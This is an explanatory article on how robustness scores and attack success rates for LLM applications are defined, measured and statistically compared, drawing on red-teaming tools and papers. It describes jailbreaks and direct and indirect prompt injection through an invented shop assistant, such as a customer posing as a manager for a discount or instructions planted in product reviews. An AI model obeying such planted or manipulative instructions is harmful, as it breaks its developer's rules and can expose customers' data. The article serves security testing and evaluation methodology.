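# Robustness scores for LLM applications: how bypass rates are defined, measured and compared

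## What a robustness score counts

A robustness score for an application built on a large language model (LLM) is the share of a set of attacks that the application withstands. If a tester sends 50 attacks to a customer-service chatbot and it withstands 40, its robustness score is 80% and its bypass rate, which research papers usually call the attack success rate (ASR), is 20%. People mostly want these figures for comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: whether one system is more vulnerable than another, whether a fix made a system safer, and whether one attack method beats another.

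An LLM takes in text and produces a continuation of it, and an LLM application uses such a model for a particular job. In an invented example, an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about orders and returns. The shop's developer has written a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before every customer's messages. It tells the model to help with orders and returns, offer no discount above 10%, disclose nothing about other customers, and keep the instructions private. When a customer asks about a product, the application also fetches help pages and customer reviews and passes them to the model. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the developer's rules when a customer's message or a stranger's review conflicts with them.

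### Attacks, batteries and judges

*When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of automated vulnerability scanners, defines an attack as a prompt and response meant to elicit behaviour that violates safety constraints or a predefined policy. The two families of attack that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker rewords a request that the model ought to refuse, or changes the system's settings, until the model complies. A customer who gets the shop's assistant to write abuse about a neighbour has jailbroken it. OWASP, a software-security foundation, describes prompt injection in *AI security testing* as feeding the model manipulative instructions to bring about a malicious outcome. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the chat, say by posing as the shop's manager to get a bigger discount. It is indirect if the attacker plants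 them in something the application will read later, such as a product review, in which case the person chatting at that moment may be an innocent customer.

Promptfoo, which makes testing tools, says security teams often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, although the two target different parts of a system. The confusion is understandable because many attacks fit both descriptions, and tool makers classify those attacks differently.

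An attack battery is the fixed set of attacks a tester runs to produce a score. The open-source scanner in promptfuzz's *Adversarial security testing framework for LLM applications* has a battery of 165 attacks: 40 jailbreaks, 40 injections, 30 attempts to extract data, 25 attempts to repurpose the assistant, and 30 edge cases such as very long inputs and odd characters.

Somebody or something then has to decide, for each response, whether the attack got through. This judge can be a person, a rule or another language model. DataRobot's *Prompt-Injection Resistance* test uses about the simplest rule there is. Each attack tries to make the assistant emit a known string, and a few lines of code search the reply for it. DataRobot calls the check un-foolable, which is a bit generous: an assistant that refused, and repeated the string while refusing, would still fail. (Judges make worse errors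 than that, and a later section deals with them.)

With a battery and a judge in hand, the definitions are short:

- robustness score = attacks defended ÷ attacks run
- bypass rate = 1 − robustness score

Nearly all the trouble is in what goes into the denominator.

### Runs without a verdict

The definitions assume that every attack ends in a defence or a bypass. In practice, connections time out, applications crash, and a judge model sometimes returns text with no readable verdict. Suppose the shop runs 50 attacks, and 36 end in a defence, 6 in a bypass, and 8 without a verdict.

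| What the tester does with the 8 | Calculation | Robustness score | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 36 / 42 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Counts them as defended | 44 / 50 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Counts them as bypassed | 36 / 50 | 72.0% | 28.0% |

The scores span 16 percentage points even though the responses are the same. A careless report can make a worse mistake by giving 36/50 as the robustness score and 6/50 as the bypass rate, which add up to 84% instead of 100%.

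Scores commonly leave out results that can't be graded. The security company Palo Alto Networks bases its success rate only on attacks that yield a valid response, according to its *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*. The scanner garak drops unscoreable outputs from the total but counts them separately, so a test with no scoreable outputs appears as 0/0 beside the number of missing runs, according to its *Reporting* page. *Scoring Policy*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example for the institute's evaluation software, Inspect. Of four samples, one is correct, one is incorrect, one crashes during scoring and one gets an unreadable verdict from the grading model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, leaving out the last two. If the third sample had crashed earlier, while the model was still working, the tester could have set Inspect to score the unfinished work.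 If that work was scored as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

Whether to leave out failed runs depends on why they failed. A rate limit at the model provider is unrelated to the attack, so dropping that run only shrinks the sample. But some attacks consist of malformed or enormous inputs, and if these crash the application, dropping the failed runs biases the sample. DefectDojo, a system for tracking security findings, separates undetermined results from errors when it imports results from PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. It records an "undetermined" result as a low-severity finding because a human still needs to read the conversation. It records an "error", such as a timeout, as information only, because the attack never finished and established nothing about the target. Microsoft's code documentation lists only success, failure and undetermined, so anyone comparing PyRIT results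 should check which set of outcomes was used.

Scoring conventions borrowed from tests of ability can also mislead when applied to robustness. By default, Inspect scores an empty reply, or a refusal that its scorer detects, as zero, which makes sense if the model was supposed to solve a maths problem. Under attack, an assistant that returns nothing has leaked nothing, so the same result should count as a successful defence, although a silent assistant may frustrate the shop's honest customers.

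The simple remedy is to publish all the counts. With the counts of 36, 6 and 8, a reader can calculate each version of the score and see that the full battery would have given a score between 72% and 88%.

### What Prompt Fuzzer counts as one test

One example is Prompt Security's *Prompt Fuzzer*, an open-source tool that attacks a developer's system prompt and reports how well it held up. The tool sorts what Prompt Security calls "attack type attempts" into "broken" (the model succumbed), "resilient" (the model resisted) and "errors" (the result was inconclusive).

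Prompt Fuzzer's "attack type attempt" is an awkward unit because "attempt" usually means something else. The tool has 16 attack types and a setting for the number of attempts, which its documentation describes as the number of different attack prompts. Elsewhere, an attempt usually means sending one attack once and getting one response, so ten attempts can all use the same text. Going by the documentation's wording, raising the number of attempts in Prompt Fuzzer adds different attack texts to the test set.

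The Prompt Security product page advertises a "security score" based on the outcomes, but neither that page nor the documentation gives a formula for it. Without one, the same results can produce different scores, even if no run ends in an error. Suppose the shop runs three prompts for each of the 16 types and one prompt gets through. The assistant withstood 47 of 48 prompts (97.9%), but 15 of 16 types (93.8%) if a type counts as broken when any of its prompts gets through. If some runs do end in errors, the score also depends on which of the three options in the table above is used.

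The battery and the judge have also changed over time. An older copy of Prompt Security's documentation lists 15 attack types. It lacks the sixteenth, an indirect injection test that places malicious instructions in the documents the application retrieves. Before the release announced in Prompt Security's *Now Available* (2024), the tool looked for words of refusal in the response. After it, several of the tests compared the response with an expected one. The same release let users add their own attacks or run only selected ones. Two "Prompt Fuzzer scores" may therefore be based on different attacks and different ways of judging the responses.

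Prompt Fuzzer adapts its attacks to context from the system prompt. Help Net Security's *Prompt Fuzzer*, a news item on the tool, describes users repeatedly hardening their prompts and watching the score rise. If editing the prompt also changes the attacks, some of that rise could come from an easier test.

### Averages and weights

Even if every run gets a clear verdict, the results of a battery of attacks can be reduced to a single number in more than one way. Here are invented results for two versions of the shop's system prompt on the same 100 attacks, with a weight for how much harm each kind of attack would do if it worked.

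| Category | Attacks | Old prompt: defended | New prompt: defended | Harm weight per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 60 | 57 (95%) | 60 (100%) | 1 |
| Direct injection | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 3 |
| Indirect injection | 10 | 4 (40%) | 3 (30%) | 10 |
| **Plain average over attacks** | | **85.0%** | **87.0%** | |
| **Average of the category scores** | | **71.7%** | **70.0%** | |
| **Average weighted by harm** | | **67.6%** | **64.8%** | |

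For the old prompt, the plain average is (57 + 24 + 4) / 100. The category average is (95 + 80 + 40) / 3. The harm-weighted average, with each count multiplied by its weight, is (57 × 1 + 24 × 3 + 4 × 10) / (60 × 1 + 30 × 3 + 10 × 10), or 169/250.

The new prompt is better on the plain average and worse on the other two. (Differences this small could easily be luck, which the next section covers, but the arithmetic would be the same with ten times as many attacks.) The plain average depends on how many attacks of each type are in the battery, and a battery has 60 jailbreaks mostly because that is how many somebody found. Averaging by category gives each attack in a small category much more weight, so one extra indirect injection now moves the total by 3.3 points and one extra jailbreak by about 0.6. Harm weights come closest to what the shop cares about, since a leaked home address is much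 worse than a rude poem. But the weights are guesses, and whoever chooses them should do so before seeing the results.

garak has two answers to this. In its breakdown by attack technique it pools the counts, as the plain average does, with the wrinkle that the unit is one response checked by one detector, so a response that two detectors check enters the total twice. For its overall grades, which run from 1 (worst) to 5, it takes the minimum, "to avoid obscuring important failures". The minimum over categories in the shop's table would be 40% for the old prompt and 30% for the new one. That is harsh, but nobody could read it as good news about indirect injection.

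### Grades that involve no attacks

Some tools give a system prompt a grade out of 100 that looks like a robustness score but has no connection with a bypass rate. Lilly Tech Systems' *Prompt Injection Tester*, for example, scans a pasted prompt for keywords and patterns from a checklist, without running it on a model. The most heavily weighted checklist items are resisting attempts to override the instructions and marking off untrusted input. Lilly Tech Systems says that a high score means the prompt states the right rules and does not guarantee that a model will follow them.

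The checklist runs no attacks, so there is no total from which to calculate a bypass rate, and a grade of 70 does not mean that 30% of attacks would succeed. The grade would stay the same if the shop switched to a much weaker model. The same page offers a template that covers every check on the list, so a developer could presumably get most of the marks by pasting it in. A checklist is still useful because it can catch a forgotten rule in a few seconds.

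The two kinds of number are easy to confuse when one tool produces both. Prompt Hardener, an open-source toolkit in the programme of the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference (*Prompt Hardener*, 2025), uses an LLM to assess the system prompt against set criteria and improve it. The toolkit then runs a collection of attacks against the improved prompt, and only these runs can yield a bypass rate.

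Other scores are based on real attacks but are not rates. Palo Alto Networks reports an overall "risk score" alongside its attack success rate. garak adds a relative score that compares a system with others tested recently, so an unchanged application's score can change when the comparison group changes.

### What the score is an estimate of

So far, the score has described how a particular application fared against a particular set of attacks, as graded by a particular judge. The shop runs the test because it also wants to predict how its assistant will fare against future attackers, which the test did not observe.

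Chouldechova and colleagues use a comparison from medicine to work out what the claim needs. Suppose 65% of patients in a trial survive three years on a new treatment, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that the new treatment is better goes beyond comparing these two numbers, because it is a claim about patients outside the trial. The trial's percentages are only estimates of the survival rates in that wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand; here it is called the "target quantity". An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and its target quantity is the probability that an attack succeeds.

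To pin that probability down, Chouldechova and colleagues specify a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criteria**, written *s*: an exact rule for which responses count as undesirable. For the shop, any discount above 10% and any detail about another customer.
- **A distribution of goals**, written *D*: what attackers want, and in what proportions. Perhaps most want a discount and a few want addresses.
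- **Conditions**, written *C*: what attackers can do and know. Can they post reviews? Have they seen the system prompt? How many tries do they get?

If *P* is a goal drawn from *D* and *L(P)* is the system's response to it, then the target quantity in the simplest case, with one try per goal, is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\,[\,s(L(P); P) = 1\,]$$

or in words, the chance that the response to a randomly drawn goal meets the success criteria. The shop's robustness score is an estimate of 1 − α. Nobody can observe *s* or *D* directly, so the test uses stand-ins: the judge for *s* and the battery for *D*. Chouldechova and colleagues developed all this for jailbreaks of models, and they argue that it carries over to other kinds of red teaming. It fits an application rather well, because the developer knows the application's rules and can write *s* down.

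Under their sufficient condition, two success rates can be compared if the target quantities are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own target quantity.

A bypass rate from attackers who can only type in the chat is not comparable with one from attackers who can also plant reviews, and a rate for one try is not comparable with a rate for fifty, however large the samples. Comparing scores across categories within one battery is also suspect. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test makers rarely calibrate difficulty across risk areas, so a system may face easy attacks on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. In the shop's table, 95% on jailbreaks and 40% on indirect injection might mean that the assistant is weak against planted text, or just that the ten indirect attacks were stronger. The comparison would be sound if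 the attacks in each category were a fair sample of what users send, in which case the scores would estimate rates in actual use.

A larger battery reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't make a test valid if the test measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of the criterion "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'", which is precise but useless. Repeating the same procedure doesn't ensure a valid comparison either. If the developers of a new version trained it on the test itself, repeating the test is worthless for comparing the two versions. Procedures can also differ and still measure the same thing. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, under one shared definition.

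### Test prompts that break no rule

Chouldechova and colleagues found the clearest failure of validity in the test prompts of a large jailbreak evaluation by Chu and colleagues. The evaluation used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even with no jailbreak applied, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the requests and Vicuna 7B with 52%. In some categories, including adult content, compliance was 80% to 94%.

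That result is less alarming once one reads the requests. One in the adult-content category is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and it is hard to see how an answer would violate any provider's policy, reasonably read. In the category of political activities, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in that category against the version of the policy that was probably in force. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something, which it can answer yes to without doing it.

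The seven borderline cases are arguable. OpenAI's policy forbade "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it, and general advice might count as facilitating if the word is read broadly. The success rate then depends on how testers interpret the policy, so they have to settle on an interpretation before running the test.

An application's developer can run into the same problem with any ready-made set of attacks. Prompt Security's tool, for example, has an attack type that uses languages other than English to get around restrictions or pull the assistant off topic. A shop with French customers wants its assistant to answer in French, so a judge that treated every French answer as a bypass would count acceptable answers as failures. Suppose 5 of 50 attacks ask for nothing the shop forbids, and the assistant answers those 5 and withstands the rest. If the judge counts the 5 answers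 as bypasses, the assistant scores 90% even though all 45 real attacks failed.

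## How much chance there is in one score

A robustness score depends partly on chance, even with a well-chosen battery and a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose the shop's assistant would withstand 90% of all the attacks the shop has in mind, and the tester picks 20 of them at random. Under the binomial distribution, the assistant withstands all 20 about one time in eight and 16 or fewer about one time in seven, so the same assistant with the same system prompt can score 100% in one test and 80% in the next.

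To put a size on this luck, treat the battery as *n* yes-or-no trials. In each trial the application withstands the attack with the same unknown probability θ (this is 1 − α in the notation above), and no trial affects another. Real batteries often break that last assumption, as we'll see. A single trial has variance θ(1 − θ), and the average of *n* trials has that variance divided by *n*. The tester doesn't know θ, so the observed score θ̂ stands in for it. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

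$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta\,(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

If an application defends against 18 of 20 attacks, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks, so halving it takes four times as many attacks.

### Intervals near 0% and 100%

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook method goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For 18 out of 20, that gives 76.9% to 103.1%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. With 20 attacks, every score from 85% up to 95% gives an upper limit above 100%. A perfect score is worse, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty even if the tester ran only two attacks.

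Both faults come from computing the standard error at the observed score, as if that were the true rate. Wilson's method, from 1927, computes it at each candidate true rate instead. Its interval contains every θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of that θ. At a true rate of 69.9%, for example, the standard error with 20 attacks is 10.3 points, and 1.96 of those just reach up to 90%. At 97.2% the standard error is only 3.7 points, and 1.96 of those just reach down to 90%. So the Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 is 69.9% to 97.2%. In general, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is

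$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}$$

The first term is almost exactly the score the tester would get after adding two defended attacks and two bypasses to the results. These additions move the centre away from the end of the scale.

| Defended | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
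|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 27.2% to 72.8% | 29.8% to 70.2% |
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% | 69.6% to 97.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + defended and 1 + bypassed, which comes from treating every true rate as equally likely and then updating on the results.

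Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the textbook interval is based. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained it too rarely. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

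The textbook 95% interval contains the true rate 92.5% of the time on average over all true rates, but it does worse near the top of the scale, where developers mostly hope the applications they test are. If the true rate is 95% and the battery has 20 attacks, there is a 36% chance of a perfect score, which shrinks the interval to the single point 100% and excludes the true rate. The interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time in this case, as calculated by adding up the binomial probabilities.

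Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook interval for evaluations with many questions, and two of his three opening examples have thousands. Bowyer and colleagues don't object to it at that size, but they decline to name a number of questions above which it becomes safe, and they point out that the better intervals are just as easy to compute. I see no reason to prefer the textbook interval for a battery of 50 attacks.

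A small sample gives an imprecise score whichever formula is used for the interval. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) give the example of 150 harmful prompts, 75 of which succeed. The 95% interval for the bypass rate is 41.7% to 58.3%, almost 17 points wide. They find that commonly used safety datasets hold 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies use only 40 or 50. For a robustness score of 90%, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96% with 50 attacks, 84% to 94% with 150, and 87% to 92% with 500.

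### When nothing gets through

A battery with zero bypasses looks like the best possible news, and there is a simple way to work out how good it is. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

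For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean run of 20 attacks leaves room for a bypass rate of up to 15% (13.9% without the approximation), and a clean run of 50 for up to 6%. Zero harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57%. (The whole 5% risk of error sits at one end here, so these bounds are slightly tighter than the two-sided intervals in the table.)

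A test run without failures is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, while a model that fails on one in 1,000 has a 59% chance. Lowering the second figure to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. A run of 520 without a failure is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is decent evidence for the lower rate, but only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence.

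The bound depends heavily on what is counted in *n*, as one published result of 0% shows. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences on applications built on two older models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B: a rule-based filter, a "coordinator" model that screened the user's message, and a chain in which a guard model checked the answer. The abstract reports 55 unique attacks, 400 attack instances, and a success rate of 0% with the defences on. If *n* is 400, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%, so the defences would seem to let through fewer than one attack in 100.

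Only 200 of the 400 runs used a defence. The detailed results list no successful attacks in those runs and 55 in the 200 without a defence. The upper bound on the success rate with a defence is therefore 1.5%, but this figure combines three different defences. The filter was tested in 100 runs, which gives a bound of about 3%. The coordinator and the chain were tested in 50 runs each, which gives a bound of about 6% for each.

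The 200 runs also reused 55 attacks. If an application nearly always responds to the same attack in the same way, repeating it adds almost no information, and it makes sense to count attacks rather than runs. Zero bypasses in 55 attacks gives an upper bound of a little over 5%. Hossain and colleagues list a separate set of 15 attacks for each of the two multi-agent designs, and if each design faced only its own set, the bound for each is about 18%. The defences may well be better than these bounds suggest, but the experiment is too small to show it. Many of the attacks were also weak tests, since attacks failed in nearly three quarters of the runs without a defence.

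### Attacks from the same template

Trials are not independent when their attacks are closely related, and reusing the same attack is the extreme case. People who build batteries often write a few templates and fill each with different requests, or paraphrase one attack many times. If one of these attacks exploits a weakness in an application, the others made from the same template or original attack probably will too.

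Say a template produces *m* attacks, each result has variance *v*, and any two results from the template have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is *mv* for the separate results plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* for the pairs, which comes to *mv* multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attacks that would give the same precision. The effective sample size equals the number of attacks when ρ is 0 and the number of templates when ρ is 1.

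A battery of 100 attacks made from 10 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template, has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and an effective sample size of 100/5.5, or about 18. If the score is 90%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3 points, but the correct figure is about 7. The test is therefore about as precise as the 20-attack test at the start of this section.

A correlation of 0.5 seems plausible for paraphrases of the same attack. At a bypass rate of 10%, it means that once one attack from a template has succeeded, the chance for any sibling rises from 10% to 55%. I know of no standard figure for attacks, but Miller reports how much clustering increased the standard error when Anthropic's models took tests of ability. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large.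 The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which puts the same 250 maths problems into ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If we ignore differences in cluster size, the design effect formula gives correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for these ratios, so 0.5 is at the high end of a range that occurs in practice.

The effective sample size gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, but Kaur warns against putting it into an exact interval as though it were a count of real trials. If 100 independent attacks produce no bypass, the upper bound on the bypass rate is 3%. Putting the effective sample size of 18 into the rule of three instead gives about 16%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own bypass rate and gives about 10% with the same correlation of 0.5. Compared with that model, assuming independence makes the bound far too low, and using the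 effective sample size makes it too high.

Scores between 0% and 100% have a similar problem. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlations from the results. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it contained the true rate too rarely when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in did well at every sample size. A battery with ten templates is easily small enough for this to matter. Testers can at least publish the number of templates and the results for each one.

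The same question about what counts as one trial applies to human attackers. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur would count them all as one trial. A second trial would require starting from scratch, with a different person or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

### Running the same attacks again

LLM applications usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once can succeed when repeated. Averaging the scores from several runs of the same attacks reduces the effect of this randomness, but it doesn't remove every source of chance in the score.

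Let θᵢ be the chance that the application withstands attack *i* on any one run. One source of noise is the choice of attacks, since another tester's 50 might have been easier or harder. The other is the way the model happened to respond. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. For *n* independently chosen attacks, each run *r* times, the variance of the score is

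$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) + \frac{E[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{r}\right)$$

The number of repeats *r* divides only the part due to the model's responses. More attacks shrink both parts.

Suppose that four fifths of the possible attacks on the shop's assistant never work, and that the remaining fifth work half the time. The true robustness is 90%. The variance between attacks is 0.04, and the average variance within an attack is 0.05. (They add up to 0.09, which is 0.9 × 0.1, so with one run per attack the formula gives the ordinary standard error.)

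| Test | Total runs | Standard error, for all possible attacks | Standard error, for the attacks in the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks, 1 run each | 50 | 4.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 attacks, 5 runs each | 250 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 attacks, 20 runs each | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 250 attacks, 1 run each | 250 | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

Five runs of 50 attacks require as many responses as one run of 250 attacks, but leave a much larger error. More than five runs would reduce the error only slightly, because it can't fall below 2.8 points with these 50 attacks. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

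Repeated runs of one attack form a cluster, just as attacks from one template do. For 250 runs of 50 attacks, the true standard error is 3.2 points, but treating the runs as 250 independent trials gives 1.9. Miller's remedy is to average the runs of each attack and then compute the standard error from the 50 averages.

The last column of the table applies only to these 50 attacks. Wang compares this case to a driving test whose questions are published in advance, where all that matters is how one does on those questions. A shop might be in that position if its battery consists of attacks that happened last year and it wants to know whether they would still work. The choice of attacks is then not a source of error, and the shop can find the answer by running enough repeats. If the battery stands for future attacks, the shop needs the larger figure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with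 Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use "benchmark accuracy" for the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for the wider population.

Even the larger figure assumes that the battery is a random sample of the wider population of attacks, which hardly any battery is. People collect the attacks from papers and forums or write them themselves, and next year's attackers will draw on other sources. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for the difference between the attacks in the battery and future attacks, which could easily be larger.

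Reports of repeated runs also need to say what they counted. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which says that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Taken per prompt, that is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. So nobody outside can work out the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would meet. (Counting a prompt as a failure if any of several responses fails is a different measure altogether, and has a section of its own below.)

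### Turning the randomness off

A tester could avoid noise in the responses by setting the temperature to zero. Most models have this setting, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. Beyer and colleagues report that this is the most common setup in robustness research. It makes results repeatable, but the chatbots customers use generally run with some randomness, so the test measures a different system. A model can look safe at temperature zero and still produce harmful text fairly often at ordinary settings.

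Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably make the score more precise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if it was below. This removes the noise in the responses but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score also rises from 67% to 75%. Wang saw a similar trade-off on a real coding test. At a temperature of 0.8 most of the noise came from the responses, at 0.2 most came from the questions, and the total was about the same. Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so the split may be different for attacks.

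The two-part formula leaves out other choices that affect scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds terms for the wording of prompts and for how wording interacts with the test item, the model and the temperature. For the shop, a judge model with slightly reworded instructions might give the same responses a different score. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the technical setup, which differed in details such as the template around the messages and the model's numerical precision. With a system prompt in place, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and a confidence interval calculated for any one setup would not account for this variation.

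### The case for small batteries

Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets, but they also explain why researchers use small ones. The main reason is cost. Some automated attacks search for a wording that works, and can need hundreds of thousands of queries for a single harmful request, so a dataset ten times larger would be too expensive for many university groups. Small datasets also let researchers try ideas quickly.

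A small test set can reveal an effect if it is large enough. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which attacks tailored to each model reached very high success rates on just 50 requests. If 48 of 50 attacks succeed, the Wilson interval for the bypass rate is 87% to 99%, which is enough to conclude that the defence is poor. Even a single success can show a developer that something needs fixing. If one of 20 attacks gets a shop's assistant to reveal a customer's address, and works again when the tester repeats it, the shop has a problem to fix, however wide the interval around the 95% block rate.

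The cost argument for small samples is weaker when an application developer has a fixed set of prewritten attacks, since each run takes one response or short conversation and one judgement. Large effects are also less common where developers most want precision. An application that already withstands 95% of the attacks can improve by at most 5 percentage points, and 50 attacks are too few to measure a change that small with any confidence.

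Beyer and colleagues also defend small sets on the grounds that 100 carefully selected questions can closely reproduce a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. But MMLU tests ability, and selecting good questions requires knowing how hard each one is. Wang argues that no small set of questions, however chosen, can give a reliable signal when responses vary a lot from run to run. A developer would need evidence that this kind of selection works for attacks before relying on it.

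When each group picks its own 50 prompts from a larger set, often without saying how, the next group has to rerun every earlier method on its own selection to get a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues propose that each dataset include a small, fixed subset for trying things out, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. The shop could do the same, running 20 attacks while someone edits the system prompt and the full set before the new version goes live.

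## Comparing two scores for the same application

Suppose the shop runs 40 attacks against its assistant, which withstands 28 of them. A developer rewrites the system prompt and runs the same attacks again. This time the assistant withstands 34, so its robustness score has risen from 70% to 85%. The new prompt may well have made the assistant more robust, but the two scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

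One approach is to treat the scores as if they came from two unrelated tests, though this ignores the most useful fact about the comparison, that both prompts faced the same attacks. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two variances, so the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/40 + 0.85 × 0.15/40), or 9.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the rise goes from −3 to 33 points, so the new prompt could be slightly worse than the old one or much better.

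### Attacks whose result changed

In a paired comparison, the tester matches the two sets of results attack by attack. Here are two ways 28 could have become 34.

| Result | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts withstood the attack | 28 | 25 |
| Only the new prompt withstood it (fixed) | 6 | 9 |
| Only the old prompt withstood it (newly broken) | 0 | 3 |
| Neither prompt withstood it | 6 | 3 |
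| **Exact McNemar test** | **p = 0.03** | **p = 0.15** |

An attack that both prompts withstood is no evidence about which prompt is better, and neither is an attack that beat both. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, meaning the attacks that one prompt withstood and the other didn't. If the rewrite made no difference, each discordant pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a tossed coin. McNemar's test, from 1947, gives the probability that coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. With *b* fixed attacks and a smaller number *c* of newly broken ones, the exact version is

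$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for splits that favour the old prompt just as strongly, which would have been equally surprising. In case A, the probability that all six coins land the same way is 2/64, or 0.03. In case B, the probability that nine or more of twelve coins land the same way is 0.15. By the usual 5% convention, the developer can claim an improvement in case A but not in case B.

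Totals of 28 and 34 are consistent with anything from zero to six newly broken attacks. One raises *p* to 0.07, and six raise it to 0.24. A *p* of 0.15 means that chance could easily have produced this much change, but it doesn't show that the rewrite was useless.

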